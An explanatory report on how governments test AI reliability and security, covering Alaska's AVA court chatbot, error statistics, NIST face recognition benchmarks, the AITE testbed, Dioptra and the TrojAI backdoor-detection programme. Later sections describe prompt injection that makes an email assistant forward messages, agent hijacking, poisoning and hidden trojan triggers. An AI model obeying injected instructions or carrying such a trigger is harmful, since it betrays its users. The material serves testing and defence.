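# How governments test AI models for reliability and security before using them

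## What it means to validate an AI model before a government uses it

Government agencies use AI models to answer questions from the public, match faces, sort benefit claims and help staff draft documents. Most agencies buy or rent these models from outside companies rather than train their own, so they have to decide whether a product that works well in general will work for them. Validation means gathering evidence that a model, or the larger system around it, does what the agency needs in its intended use. Public bodies in the United States, Britain, Australia and Singapore have developed test environments, software tools and written frameworks for validation.

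A small but unusually well-documented example is the Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA), a chatbot that Alaska's state courts built to answer questions about probate, the court process for passing on a dead person's property. The courts planned a three-month project, but it took well over a year, according to NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn’t go smoothly* (2026). Aubrie Souza, a consultant on the project from the National Center for State Courts, attributed the whole delay to the work of getting the answers right. Stacey Marz, the court system's administrative director, wanted complete accuracy because people who act on a wrong or partial answer could do real damage to an estate or a family. Early versions fell well short of that. The designers meant AVA to draw only on the court's own material, but when testers asked where to get legal help, it referred them to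 the alumni network of an Alaska law school, even though the state has none.

An official in Marz's position would need answers to several questions before switching AVA on, and no single test covers them all. She would need to know how often it gives wrong answers to the questions Alaskans actually ask, in their own words, and whether those errors are harmless or lead someone to file the wrong form. She would also need to know whether a question that gets a good answer one day still gets one the next, and whether a malicious user could get the chatbot to say something embarrassing or worse. Finally, she would need some idea of how long her evidence will stay valid once the supplier replaces the underlying model.

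### Validation and its neighbours

Engineers distinguish validation from verification. Verification checks whether a product meets its written specification. Validation checks whether it does what its users need, which the specification may have described badly or left out. A product can therefore pass verification but fail validation. Early versions of AVA, for example, offered condolences. People in user tests, some of whom may well have been grieving, found this tiresome because everyone in their lives was already telling them how sorry they were. Few specifications would forbid sympathy, so those versions would probably have passed verification. The team removed the condolences after the user tests revealed the problem.

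Much American work on AI testing starts from definitions that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, has adopted from international standards. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of a risk management framework that the agency is now revising, ties validation to "a specific intended use or application". Taken strictly, this means nobody can validate a model in general. If a court validates a chatbot for probate questions in Alaska, the evidence does not automatically apply to questions about divorce, or about probate in Oregon.

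In the same chapter, NIST defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, for a given period and under given conditions. AVA would be reliable if it kept answering ordinary probate questions correctly for as long as the court used it. Robustness means maintaining that performance when inputs or conditions change, such as when a user misspells "executor" or describes a family arrangement that the project team had not considered. NIST extends robustness to uses that the designers did not foresee, and asks that a system in an unfamiliar setting at least fail in ways that limit the harm.

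A secure system resists deliberate attempts to make it misbehave, leak data or serve an attacker. Security overlaps with robustness, since an attacker can exploit the same weakness that a typing error exposes, but for statistical reasons the two need different tests.

A testbed is a maintained environment of data, software, computers and staff for running the same tests on many models under the same conditions. The AVA team wrote its own questions and graded the answers by hand.

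It also matters whether a test covers the model alone or the whole system. The model is the trained network, and AVA runs on commercial ones such as OpenAI's GPT family. The system is the model together with its instructions, data sources, filters, tools and users. AVA's system includes the work of LawDroid, the legal technology company that built the chatbot, and the court web pages from which it may answer. Souza told NBC News that the team had trouble with hallucinations (confident false statements) with every model it tried. Much of the remedy was outside the model. Tom Martin, LawDroid's founder, worked to restrict the chatbot to the relevant probate documents.

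The Alaska Court System added another safeguard of this kind. Its public guide, *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)*, warns that AVA may make mistakes and says users should check every answer against the source pages it links to. This protects people who follow the links, but it does less for those who came to the chatbot because they found the pages hard to read. Testing the model alone would not show how many users are in that group.

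### Release, deployment and the American bodies

A company releases a model when it offers it to customers, but a government deploys the model when an agency starts using it, perhaps a year later and for a purpose the company never considered. Official language tends not to distinguish between the two. For instance, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) describes a Commerce Department unit with a role in testing frontier AI systems, the most advanced ones, "before deployment", meaning before the company releases them. This testing covers dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but it cannot establish whether a chatbot gives people the correct form for transferring a dead relative's car.

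The unit is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which sits within NIST and receives $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It began as the US AI Safety Institute and then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a name it kept until the autumn of 2026.

The latest name follows from an executive order of 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their official names and documents. The order does not change the statutory definition of artificial intelligence (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*) or existing regulations (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger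 after Trump-ordered rebrand*).

The Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which supplies the armed forces with AI tools, the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Old and new names are now both in use. NIST's topic page, for example, is titled *Super intelligence* but still lists an "AI Risk Management Framework".

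### Why ordinary software testing falls short

A tester can write down the correct output for any household when checking a conventional program that calculates a housing benefit, because the law fixes the income thresholds. The tester can then try incomes just below, at and just above each threshold. If the program gets a case right, it will keep getting that case right until somebody at the agency changes the code.

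Nobody can write a complete specification of that kind for AVA, because nobody can list every question a bereaved person might type, let alone every acceptable answer. The team instead used a list of 91 questions. According to Court Leader's Advantage (2026), a podcast for court managers, staff put each question to AVA, recorded the reply and judged its accuracy and clarity. LawDroid then refined the system, and testing resumed. Because a person had to review every answer, the full list proved too slow to repeat, so the team cut it to 16 questions according to NBC News, or 15 according to the podcast. The short list combined questions that AVA had previously got wrong, some complicated questions, and some basic ones that users seemed likely to ask often.

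That is a sensible way to catch earlier errors that return, but it is weaker evidence about everything else. The short list covers a small part of probate, and LawDroid had already used these questions to improve AVA, so a good score on them might not carry over to new ones.

Outputs also vary between runs. A language model writes its answer in small fragments of text, and the software usually picks each fragment by a weighted random draw from the likely candidates. The same question can therefore get a right answer on one run and a wrong answer on the next. A single correct reply shows that the system can answer the question, but testers need repeated trials to measure how often it does.

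An agency that rents a model may have to accept a replacement on the supplier's timetable, and its earlier test results then describe a model it no longer runs. Martin expects to check AVA regularly, and perhaps to change its instructions or its model, as companies release new models and retire old ones. He told NBC News that some models follow rules well, while others seem to want to prove themselves "the smartest guy in the room".

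### What a clean test result is worth

Suppose a test goes perfectly, with no failures at all. How bad could the system still be?

If p is the true chance of failure on any one use and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%, since a system with a higher failure rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of n-trial tests. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a p of roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

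Three hundred trials without a failure thus leave room for a failure rate of 1%, which would mean 10,000 failures over a million uses. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but 300 trials are too few to show that. Lowering the upper bound to one failure in 10,000 uses takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in 300 trials raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

AVA's lists are so short that even perfect scores would leave the bound fairly high. It would be a little over 3% after 91 correct answers out of 91, and about 17%, or one wrong answer in six, after 16 out of 16. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the rule assumes that the trials are a random sample of real use, and the AVA team picked its questions by hand. The bound also doesn't hold under a distribution shift, meaning that the inputs in service differ from those in the test.

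More trials would be cheap to run, but reviewing the answers would take a long time. Martin told NBC News that 20 queries cost about 11 cents under one technical setup, so 30,000 would cost about $165. At five minutes per answer (a guess, and perhaps a low one for legal material), a reviewer would need 2,500 hours, well over a year of full-time work. Alaska's list fits on one page largely because human judgement is scarce.

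AVA has been running since January 2026, and the court may now get better evidence. AVA keeps transcripts of questions and answers, and the Alaska Court System mentions that outside organisations might audit them and publish a report. A random draw from those transcripts would be a sample of real users' questions, which the rule of three requires, but it would come after people had acted on the answers.

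The rule gives no protection against an attacker, however large the sample. Random trials measure how often a system fails on the inputs that ordinary users happen to send, but an attacker searches for inputs that make it fail. If one possible message in ten million gets a chatbot to reveal private data, a test of 300,000 random messages would have about a 3% chance of including such a message. The chatbot would very likely pass with an excellent bound of one failure in 100,000. An attacker, however, can adjust his phrasing after each reply. Once he finds a message that works, he can share it with others and send it every time, which brings the failure rate for his messages close to 100%.

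Testers therefore have to search for weaknesses as well. In red teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail. If they succeed, the agency knows the system has a weakness, but if they don't, it knows only that this team couldn't find one with the skills and time it had. That result is useful, but the agency can't calculate a failure rate from it, and a better team might succeed soon afterward.

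A system's design can narrow what testers need to look for. AVA users cannot upload documents, and the chatbot answers only from the court's own pages. This gives attackers few ways to use prompt injection, which hides instructions in material a model reads so that the model follows them instead of the user's. An office assistant that reads incoming email is far more exposed to this attack, even if it uses the same model.

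### A proposal for a federal testbed

Alaska did all this work for one chatbot in one branch of law. If every agency did the same, the total effort would be enormous, and much of it would presumably be duplicated. *Creating an AI Testbed for Government* (Huang, 2022) proposed that the federal government set up a shared facility instead. Tina Huang, a policy program manager at Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, wrote the memo in January 2022 for a programme run by two policy organisations, the Federation of American Scientists and the Institute for Progress. The views in it are her own.

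Her testbed would examine the robustness and security of the AI models that agencies buy to serve the public, from simple rule-based programs to models that learn from data. NIST would run it with help from the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing. Lawyers, economists, ethicists and anthropologists would work there alongside computer scientists.

The process would begin with an information packet from the agency. For each model, the packet would give the intended purpose, the designer, the type of model, the data behind it and how the developers obtained them, the groups of people it affects, and any proxies, or stand-ins the model uses for success. An example from earlier in the memo suggests why the packet should list proxies. Amazon tested a hiring tool that had learned from ten years of the company's own hiring records in a male-dominated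 field, and the tool marked down applications containing the word "women". Anyone who had read in a packet that the tool used past hiring as its proxy for a good applicant would have known to check those records for bias.

A team of researchers would then decide, case by case, how to test the model, and would write up the results in a report card. In it, they would also explain their methods and reasons, describe the model's limits and how it could malfunction, set out the implications for the people it affects, and recommend how the agency should monitor it in use.

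Huang ruled out a uniform set of tests or metrics, arguing that models differ too much in their uses and effects for one scheme to fit them all. Her memo gives the example of a device for detecting collapsed lungs that was highly accurate at one clinical site but did worse at a second, where the patients were different. She acknowledged that a single system for every model and use would be ideal, but doubted that it was feasible in the near future.

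Parts of the proposal are now dated. The packet suits a model built for one purpose from a known body of data. A court that rents a general-purpose model can describe its own purpose well enough, but probably cannot say what the supplier trained the model on. The memo also sets no pass mark and gives NIST no power to stop a purchase, so an agency could receive a damning report card and still buy the model. A specialist team that designs new tests for every model would also face Alaska's bottleneck on a national scale.

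The harder problem is that a testbed saves effort when many models can go through the same tests, and Huang's design does not keep the tests the same. Her agencies would still share staff, computers and forms, and perhaps some tools. Software that puts each question to a chatbot a hundred times and logs the replies would serve a benefits office as well as a court, and so would a library of known attacks. But the correct answers to Alaskan probate questions are useful only in Alaska. NIST also leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement in context, and a court and an air force will differ on how many errors are tolerable. Every government that has built a testbed or a framework has had to decide how much of validation can be generalised and how much each agency must repeat for itself, and their decisions differ a good deal.

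## Testing on withheld data: NIST's face recognition evaluation and its 2026 AI testbed

Face recognition suits shared testing because agencies need it to do nearly the same thing. A border gate, a passport office and a police force all need software that can tell whether two photographs show the same person, and the right answer is the same for all of them. NIST has tested such software on a large scale for many years. In 2023 it split its Face Recognition Vendor Test into two programmes, as Biometric Update explained in *NIST splits FRVT into face biometrics and facial analysis evaluations*. The Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE) now covers who is in a picture, and the other programme covers questions such as how old the person looks.

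FRTE tests two main tasks. One-to-one comparison checks a face against a single photo, such as the one in a traveller's passport. One-to-many search looks for a face in a database, called a gallery.

### From a developer's software to a published error rate

A developer sends NIST working software and need not reveal how it works. In *Face Recognition*, NIST scientist Patrick Grother (2026) calls these "black box" tests and stresses that they are free and open to developers worldwide. NIST runs the software on photographs the developer never sees, which official documents call sequestered or blind data.

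The software turns each photo into a template, a list of numbers that summarises the face. It then compares two templates and produces a similarity score. NIST knows who is in each photo, so it can count the mistakes automatically, and it publishes the error rates on a leaderboard.

A face recognition test has an answer key, so it avoids the hand-marking that held up Alaska's courts and can be very large. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) used a main collection of 26.6 million photos of 12.3 million people. Few agencies could assemble a comparable collection for a single purchase.

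### Two kinds of error and one threshold

A similarity score becomes a decision only when somebody picks a threshold. If the score reaches the threshold, the software declares a match.

The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that reach the threshold. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two photos of the same person that fall below it. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches. An agency guarding a weapons store would presumably set a high threshold and accept that some staff will have to try again.

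Thresholds do not carry over between products. Some developers score similarity from 0 to 1 and others from 300 to 10,000, according to NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), and the right setting can change with a new version of the same software. Scores are also not probabilities, so a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance that the two photos show the same person.

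Database searches have their own versions of both rates. The false alarm rate (formally, the false positive identification rate) is how often a search for someone who is not in the database returns somebody anyway. The miss rate is how often a search for someone who is in the database fails to return that person.

False alarms become more likely as the database grows, because each person in it is another chance for a false match. Suppose the software compares the searched face with each of N people, and each comparison has the same small, independent chance of a false match, called the false match rate (FMR). The chance of at least one false alarm is then 1 − (1 − FMR)ᴺ, which is close to N × FMR when that product is small. At a false match rate of one in a million, a search of 12 million people would produce about 12 false matches.

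NIST works through an example in which the false match rate also differs between groups. A database holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men. Two different women falsely match once in 100,000 comparisons, two different men once in 10 million, and women never match men. A search for a woman who is not in the database has about an 18% chance of a false alarm, compared with 0.8% for a man, even though women make up only a fifth of the database.

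The formula does not fit every product. Some developers adjust each score in light of the rest of the database, and others build an index so that they can skip most comparisons. For some of these products, the false alarm rate may hardly grow with N. NIST therefore measures error rates for one-to-many search separately instead of calculating them from the one-to-one results.

The share of alarms that are false also depends on how many wanted people walk past. In a hypothetical but realistically sized example, a football stadium holds 50,000 spectators, ten of whom are on a watchlist, and the software has a false alarm rate of 0.1% and a miss rate of 10%. It would flag about nine of the ten people on the watchlist and about 50 people who are not, so roughly five alerts in six would be wrong.

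Police investigators have often searched with no threshold. The software returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, say eight, and a person looks through them. If the suspect is not in the database, all eight are wrong. The false alarm rate for such searches is therefore 100% by design, and the reviewer has to reject all eight faces to avoid a false match.

### What the face tests have found

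The best software is now very accurate on decent photographs. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reported that an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC had a miss rate of 0.15% in July 2024. In August 2026 the French company IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced "top performance" in the latest one-to-many results.

Grother used old and new algorithms to compare two photos of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2024 and 2025 found a strong match, while two from 2014 failed to match them. An agency still using face recognition software it bought a decade ago cannot assume that it performs as well as the algorithms on today's leaderboard.

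Grother says a face search will succeed "100% of the time", but only if several conditions are met. The agency must use a recent leading algorithm, and the database must contain a photo of the person that is not too old. Nobody may have manipulated the image, and its pose, lighting, sharpness and similar properties must stay within what he calls the capture envelope. He adds further caveats, including twins. Identical twins make up about 0.7% of people in the United States.

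The condition about age matters a good deal for young people. In a test Grother reports, software that Clearview AI submitted in 2024 searched a database of 1.6 million people. When the stored photo showed someone in their early teens and the new photo was taken ten years later, the software missed 15.5% of females and 22.3% of males. It did best with people first photographed between the ages of 30 and 60.

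NIST's most contentious findings concern demographic differences. Its 2019 study found that most algorithms performed unevenly across groups. The pattern remained in December 2025, with much larger gaps in false positives than in false negatives. False positives were generally more common for women, for Asian and African faces, and for the very young and the old.

False match rates can differ widely between demographic groups. NIST set one Innovatrics algorithm to an overall false match rate of three in 100,000. At that setting, it falsely matched about one pair in 16,000 among Polish men aged 20 to 35 and about one pair in 72 among Nigerian women over 65.

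To test database searches, NIST compared 858,098 photos of the kind submitted with visa applications against a database of border-crossing photos of about 350,000 people. Its records do not include ethnicity, so it used four regions of birth as a stand-in. For each algorithm, it set the threshold so that 0.2% of searches for East European women who were not in the database raised a false alarm. In one example NIST highlights, the rate for East Asian women was about 200 times higher, or around 40%. In another, the rate for West African women was about 19 times higher. But large gaps are not inevitable, because with one algorithm every group's rate was within three times that of East European women.

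These ratios depend on both the software and the make-up of the database. NIST's database held 27,994 East European women but only 10,675 West African women, so a search for a West African woman had fewer chances to go wrong. Adjusting for this difference turns the 19-fold gap per search into a gap of about 50-fold per comparison. A police force using the same software would see a wider gap than NIST did if its database contained proportionately more West African women.

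Misses and false matches have different causes and so need different remedies. Poor photography often causes misses. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* gives the examples of a camera that underexposes dark skin and one that nobody adjusts for very tall or short people. False matches occur even with excellent portraits, and one likely cause is training data with too few faces from some groups. Better cameras would therefore reduce misses, but many false matches would remain. NIST recommends that agencies set the threshold for whichever group has the highest false match rate, although this causes more misses in every other group.

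### Adding the camera and the people

Critics in Tech Policy Press have argued that NIST's pictures are too good to represent real use. NIST concedes that its collections do not contain every kind of bad image, but replies that the demographic gaps in false matches appear even without such images. That is a fair answer on false matches, but it leaves open how many passengers an airport's cameras will fail to photograph properly.

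The US Department of Homeland Security studies that question at its Maryland Test Facility, where volunteers walk through mock checkpoints. It tests the camera, the software and the person together. In an autumn 2020 trial, 582 volunteers tried 60 combinations of camera and matching software. The department reported that the median combination identified about 93% of people without masks and 77% of people with them. The best reached nearly 100% and 96%. That gap matters to buyers because they will be using one particular combination.

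*Demographic Effects in Facial Recognition and Their Dependence on Image Acquisition* (Cook et al., 2019), an earlier study at the facility, separated out the camera's effect more clearly. It tested 11 commercial systems on 363 volunteers. People with darker skin tended to take longer to get through, and two photos of the same darker-skinned person tended to get a lower similarity score. The effect on similarity varied between systems and almost vanished in the most accurate one. NIST's tests start from finished photographs, so they could not have measured the delay or shown which camera to buy.

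The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, tested police systems in the street. For a report published in 2023, about 400 volunteers mingled with the public while London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police ran live face recognition. At a threshold of 0.6, the system recognised 89% of volunteers on the watchlist. With a watchlist of 10,000 people, it raised a false alarm for about one passer-by in 6,000. NPL found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups at that threshold, but at lower ones false alarms fell disproportionately on Black people. The finding of no significant difference therefore may not hold if an officer lowers the threshold to catch more suspects.

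An example of that problem came in December 2025, when the British government published NPL's tests of the software that police use to search the Police National Database. These searches start from a stored image, such as a still from a security camera, so the tests were closer to NIST's than to a street trial. They had the advantage of examining the product police were using. At one lower threshold, the false alarm rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people (9.9% for Black women).

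The *Guardian* reported the same month that police leaders had raised the threshold in 2024 because of the bias, then reversed the decision about a month later after forces complained of losing leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. The test did not establish whether the bias or the lost leads mattered more.

Human review, the usual safeguard against false alarms, is weaker than it sounds. Grother treats the algorithm and the reviewer as one system whose false alarm rate depends on both. Good software is now far better than people at comparing unfamiliar faces, especially tired or untrained people working under time pressure. A person may still do better at ruling out a match, for example by spotting a small mark that appears in only one photo. But software searching millions of people is very good at finding a stranger who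 looks like the suspect, and the reviewer then has to tell apart two faces that the software could not. Grother points to the wrongful arrests of Robert Williams in Michigan and Nijeer Parks in New Jersey, which both involved a mistaken face match.

### The AI Technology Evaluation

In July 2026 NIST began to extend the method beyond faces. Its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) offers voluntary testing of AI models on data that their developers cannot see. NIST (2026) invites two kinds of participant. Data providers supply a dataset that nobody else can access and a task to perform on it, and receive measurements of how well leading models do. Model providers submit a model and learn how it compares with others on the same data. The first three tests measure accuracy at particular tasks, although Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* called this "AI model safety analysis".

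All three give a model images and written instructions, and all three ask for a short answer that a computer can mark.

The quantum test involves quantum dots, tiny semiconductor structures that can trap single electrons. Setting one up is slow and takes expertise. The model receives part of a chart of the device's electrical response and must give the probability that this part shows no dot, one dot or two. Four specialists independently inspected the labelled charts, according to the specification from NIST (2026).

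In the genomics test, the model receives an image of DNA sequencing data and a list of variants, which are places where a person's genome differs from a reference. It must determine whether every item on the list is correct. NIST (2026) chose images from difficult regions of the genome because most of the genome contains no variants. The score is the average of two error rates, the rate of accepting incorrect lists and the rate of rejecting correct ones.

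In the public safety test, the model classifies each set of three frames from a video as showing an emergency or not. The videos are scripted, and people watched them to supply the correct answers.

By mid-August 2026, NIST's *AITE Test Results* listed scores for only one model, an open-source model from autumn 2025 labeled "Example Model 1". Lower scores are better in every test. The last column shows the calculated score a model could get without using the images.

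| Test | Trials | Score (95% interval) | Score without looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | 641 | 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) | 0.22 or lower |
| Genome variants | 10,000 | 0.5606 (0.5492 to 0.5721) | 0.5 |
| Public safety video | 3,000 | 0.0688 (0.0309 to 0.104) | 1 |

The model did worse than blind guessing on two of the three tests. In genomics, a coin toss would make each kind of error half the time and score 0.5. In the quantum test, a model could guess by always answering "one third" for each of the three possibilities. If the truth is a single dot, the squared errors are 4/9, 1/9 and 1/9, which average 0.22, and a less clear-cut label would only lower that average. Example Model 1 was included to show that the testbed works, so its scores are little evidence of what newer models can do. But a leaderboard should print the guessing score next to the others, because a reader who saw 0.27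 alone might think it was a respectable result.

The third score looks excellent, but it depends on how NIST weights the two kinds of error. In its specification, NIST (2026) weights a false alarm 20 times as heavily as a missed emergency and assumes that 1% of cases are emergencies. It scales the result so that a system that never raises an alarm scores 1. The final score is the miss rate plus 1,980 times the false alarm rate (20 × 99). NIST penalizes false alarms because a dispatcher has to review the images. A fire service might well prefer reviewing 20 harmless scenes to missing one fire, and would then need a different formula.

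At that weight, a single false alarm in 3,000 trials would add at least 0.66 to the score. If NIST applied the formula as printed, a model that scored 0.0688 must have raised no false alarms and missed about 7% of the emergencies.

That would be a good performance, but the interval around it is too narrow. By the rule of three, having no false alarms in at most 3,000 trials is still consistent with a false alarm rate of 0.1%. Multiplied by 1,980, that rate adds almost 2 to the score, so the data cannot rule out that the model is worse than one that never raises an alarm. NIST calculated its intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from the existing results and measuring how much the score varies. If those results contain no false alarms, neither will any of the new samples, so the method treats the risk as zero. NIST acknowledged in *New Report*, which introduced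 new statistical guidance in February 2026, that common ways of reporting benchmarks can fail to quantify uncertainty accurately. Fixing the problem here would require many more trials without an emergency.

NIST plans to expand AITE in four phases. At first it will accept very few outside tests and models while it works out its procedures. It will then accept a small number with more varied tasks, then a large number, and finally a steady flow that follows emerging needs. In the road map, NIST (2026) aims for fully automated testing across hundreds of combinations of task, dataset and field. NIST gives no dates and says the pace will depend on capacity and interest.

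The road map also calls for enough security to hold controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but which agencies must still protect. That could matter more to agencies than the number of tests. Benefit files and police video can't go on a public website, so any test that uses them has to withhold the data.

### How far withheld data gets an agency

The main argument for withholding test data is that it prevents contamination, in which a model can score well because the test questions, or close variants of them, were in its training data. Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the web, so a published test can end up in the training data without anyone intending to cheat. A test that has never left NIST's computers avoids this problem. It also makes comparisons fair, because no competitor has seen it in advance. TrojAI, a US research programme on hidden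 backdoors in AI models, withholds test models for similar reasons.

Keeping test data secret becomes less effective as a developer submits more versions and keeps whichever score best, because each score reveals a little about the data. Large datasets and limits on how often a developer may submit slow this down. The long improvement in face recognition is probably too large to be explained this way, but small differences near the top of a leaderboard are somewhat suspect.

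Another drawback of withheld data is that outsiders cannot check it for mistakes. In a revised report, NIST (2021) disclosed that it had removed some images that should not have been in its face tests. Most were side views, tattoos of faces, faces on T-shirts and photographs hanging on the wall behind the person. Removing them lowered the miss rate of every algorithm. Until then, developers had no way of knowing that these images had caused some of their software's misses. NIST did find the problem, but many more people would have been looking for mistakes in a public dataset.

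The results also don't establish whether an agency should buy the software. Grother states that the face tests are neither certification nor procurement. NIST sets no pass mark, and it could hardly set one without knowing whether the software will be used to unlock a phone or to arrest someone. Without a pass mark, companies issue their own announcements. IDEMIA Public Security described NIST's benchmark as one of the industry's most "operationally relevant". That may be true compared with other benchmarks, but a police force would still have to choose a threshold and train its reviewers.

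AITE resembles real use less closely than the face tests do. When a public safety video contains an emergency, the model sees three frames from the start, middle and end of the emergency, so somebody has already found the event. In a city's camera network, a system would have to pick out the right moments from thousands of hours of uneventful footage, and a dispatcher would have to notice the alert and act on it. Every model in that test also gets the same fixed prompt, whereas an agency could adjust its instructions until they worked. In its answers to common questions, NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* warns readers not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks, and suggests that some generalisation may become possible once there are many more tests.

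An agency can narrow the gap by becoming a data provider. A benefits office could supply real case files and have NIST run many models on them, which comes closer to Huang's proposed federal testbed than anything NIST offered in 2022. But the office would first need a reliable set of correct answers. The answer in each of AITE's first three tests is yes, no or a set of probabilities. Alaska's court could supply every transcript AVA has produced, but it would still need someone to decide which replies were right.

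## Testbeds for attacks on models: Dioptra, TrojAI and Mjölnir

NIST's face tests and AITE count a model's mistakes on inputs that nobody has tampered with. An agency also needs to know how a model behaves when someone has tampered with its inputs, or with the model itself before the agency acquired it. American agencies have built separate testbeds for this, in which testers attack a model or give researchers models that the testers have already sabotaged.

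### What an attacker might do

NIST keeps a catalogue of attacks on AI, which Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) updated in *Adversarial Machine Learning*. They sort attacks partly by the attacker's aim, which may be to make a system unavailable, make it give wrong results, extract private information or, with models that generate text or images, get past the restrictions on harmful uses. They also sort attacks by what the attacker controls, since altering a photograph is much easier than altering a model's training data.

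In an evasion attack, someone leaves the model unchanged but alters an input so that the model misreads it. The alteration is often too small for a person to notice. Researchers have used such attacks to make image models read stop signs as speed limit signs.

In a poisoning attack, the attacker adds or changes some of the model's training examples, either to make the model worse in general or to make it wrong about a few chosen cases. Researchers showed as early as 2008 that this worked on spam filters.

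Poisoning can also plant a hidden trigger, known as a backdoor or trojan. In *Trojan Detection Evaluation*, Majurski, Juba and colleagues give the example of a model trained on a few extra pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them, all labelled as speed limit signs. The model reads ordinary stop signs correctly, so it passes an ordinary accuracy test, but it mistakes a stop sign with a yellow square for a speed limit sign.

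In a privacy attack, an attacker who sends a trained model enough well-chosen queries may be able to tell whether a particular person's record was in the training data, or recover part of that record. This is a concern for a hospital or benefits office that trains a model on its own files.

An attacker who hides instructions in an email, a form of prompt injection, could make an AI office assistant forward its user's messages to a stranger or send the same malicious email to everyone in the address book. The danger grows when the model is an agent, meaning that it can use tools such as a web browser or run programs. CAISI has tested how easily attackers can hijack agents in this way.

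Test results also depend on how much the simulated attacker knows. In a white-box test, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) and any defences. In a black-box test, the attacker can only send queries and read the replies. Few real attackers have white-box knowledge, but resisting a white-box attack is much stronger evidence that a model is secure than resisting black-box attacks alone.

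### Dioptra: attack, defend and measure again

Dioptra is NIST's free, open-source software for running such tests. A NIST spokesperson told SC Media that it was in a preliminary version from 2022 until its full release on 26 July 2024. Its main attraction is its modular design. Booth, Glasbrenner and colleagues (2021) write in *Securing AI Testbed (Dioptra) Documentation* that a researcher can easily swap in a different model, dataset, attack or defence.

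Swapping one part at a time makes a fair comparison possible. The tester chooses a metric, such as the share of correct answers, and measures the model on untouched data, then on the same data after an attack. The tester then repeats both runs with a defence in place. Anyone repeating the experiment needs a record of the exact version of each part, the strength of the attack and any random choices.

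For example, a transport department might use 1,000 photographs to test a model that reads road signs, before and after adding a defence.

| | Correct on ordinary photos | Correct on attacked photos |
|---|---|---|
| Before the defence | 960 | 180 |
| After the defence | 910 | 620 |

The defence corrects the model's results on 440 of the attacked photos but introduces errors on 50 ordinary ones. Such trade-offs are common. Vassilev and colleagues note that models optimised to resist attack may lose accuracy, and they recommend judging a defence on both resistance and accuracy together.

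Whether the defence is worth using depends on how often attacks happen. If a is the share of signs that somebody has tampered with, the model's overall error rate is 0.04(1 − a) + 0.82a without the defence and 0.09(1 − a) + 0.38a with it. The defence therefore increases the total number of mistakes if a is below about 0.10, or one sign in ten. The department might still want it, because a saboteur would pick the signs where a mistake does most harm. If a mistake on an attacked sign is 100 times as harmful as an ordinary one, the defence reduces total harm once attackers reach more than about one sign in 900. Software can measure the four error rates in the table, but the department has to estimate the share of signs attacked and the relative harm of a mistake on one of them.

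The figure of 620 may also overstate the benefit of the defence, because it comes from an attack designed without this defence in mind. If the testers redesigned the attack to get round the defence, the figure might drop to 250, and most of the benefit would disappear.

For many agencies the larger obstacle is access to the model. At the time of the 2024 release, Dioptra worked only on models that users host on their own computers, according to Miurio Huang, a reporter for the trade site BTW. That would exclude a court or benefits office that rents a commercial model over the internet, as Alaska's courts do. The contract may also forbid testing that is technically possible. JD Supra's *AI Testing*, a legal commentary on the release, advised users to check their licence for restrictions on testing software and to make sure a test would not disrupt the supplier's service. An agency would do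 better to negotiate the right to attack a model before it signs the contract.

### TrojAI: looking for a trigger nobody has described

Someone using Dioptra knows which attack is under way, but the buyer of a model with a hidden trigger does not know that an attack has taken place or that the trigger is a yellow square. The buyer usually cannot inspect the training data either, because the supplier has it.

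The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, announced the TrojAI programme in 2019 to find out whether a trigger could be detected from the finished model alone. The final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes the results.

NIST and its partners trained 19,264 models for the programme and put triggers in about half of them. The models ranged in size from simple malware classifiers to language models with up to 9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Teams from universities and companies wrote detectors, programs that estimate the probability that a model contains a trigger.

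In most rounds of the competition, NIST divided the models into three sets. It published one for the teams to learn from and withheld another for scoring. Teams could submit a new version of their detector roughly every 12 hours, which made it possible to tune the detector to the scoring set, so NIST withheld a third set to catch any team that had done so. NIST ran each detector on a machine with no internet connection. It did not send the test models to the teams because researchers might then have identified the trojaned ones by hand, and IARPA wanted an automatic tool. This arrangement was more complicated, and it caused the teams a good deal of trouble with software that crashed on NIST's computers.

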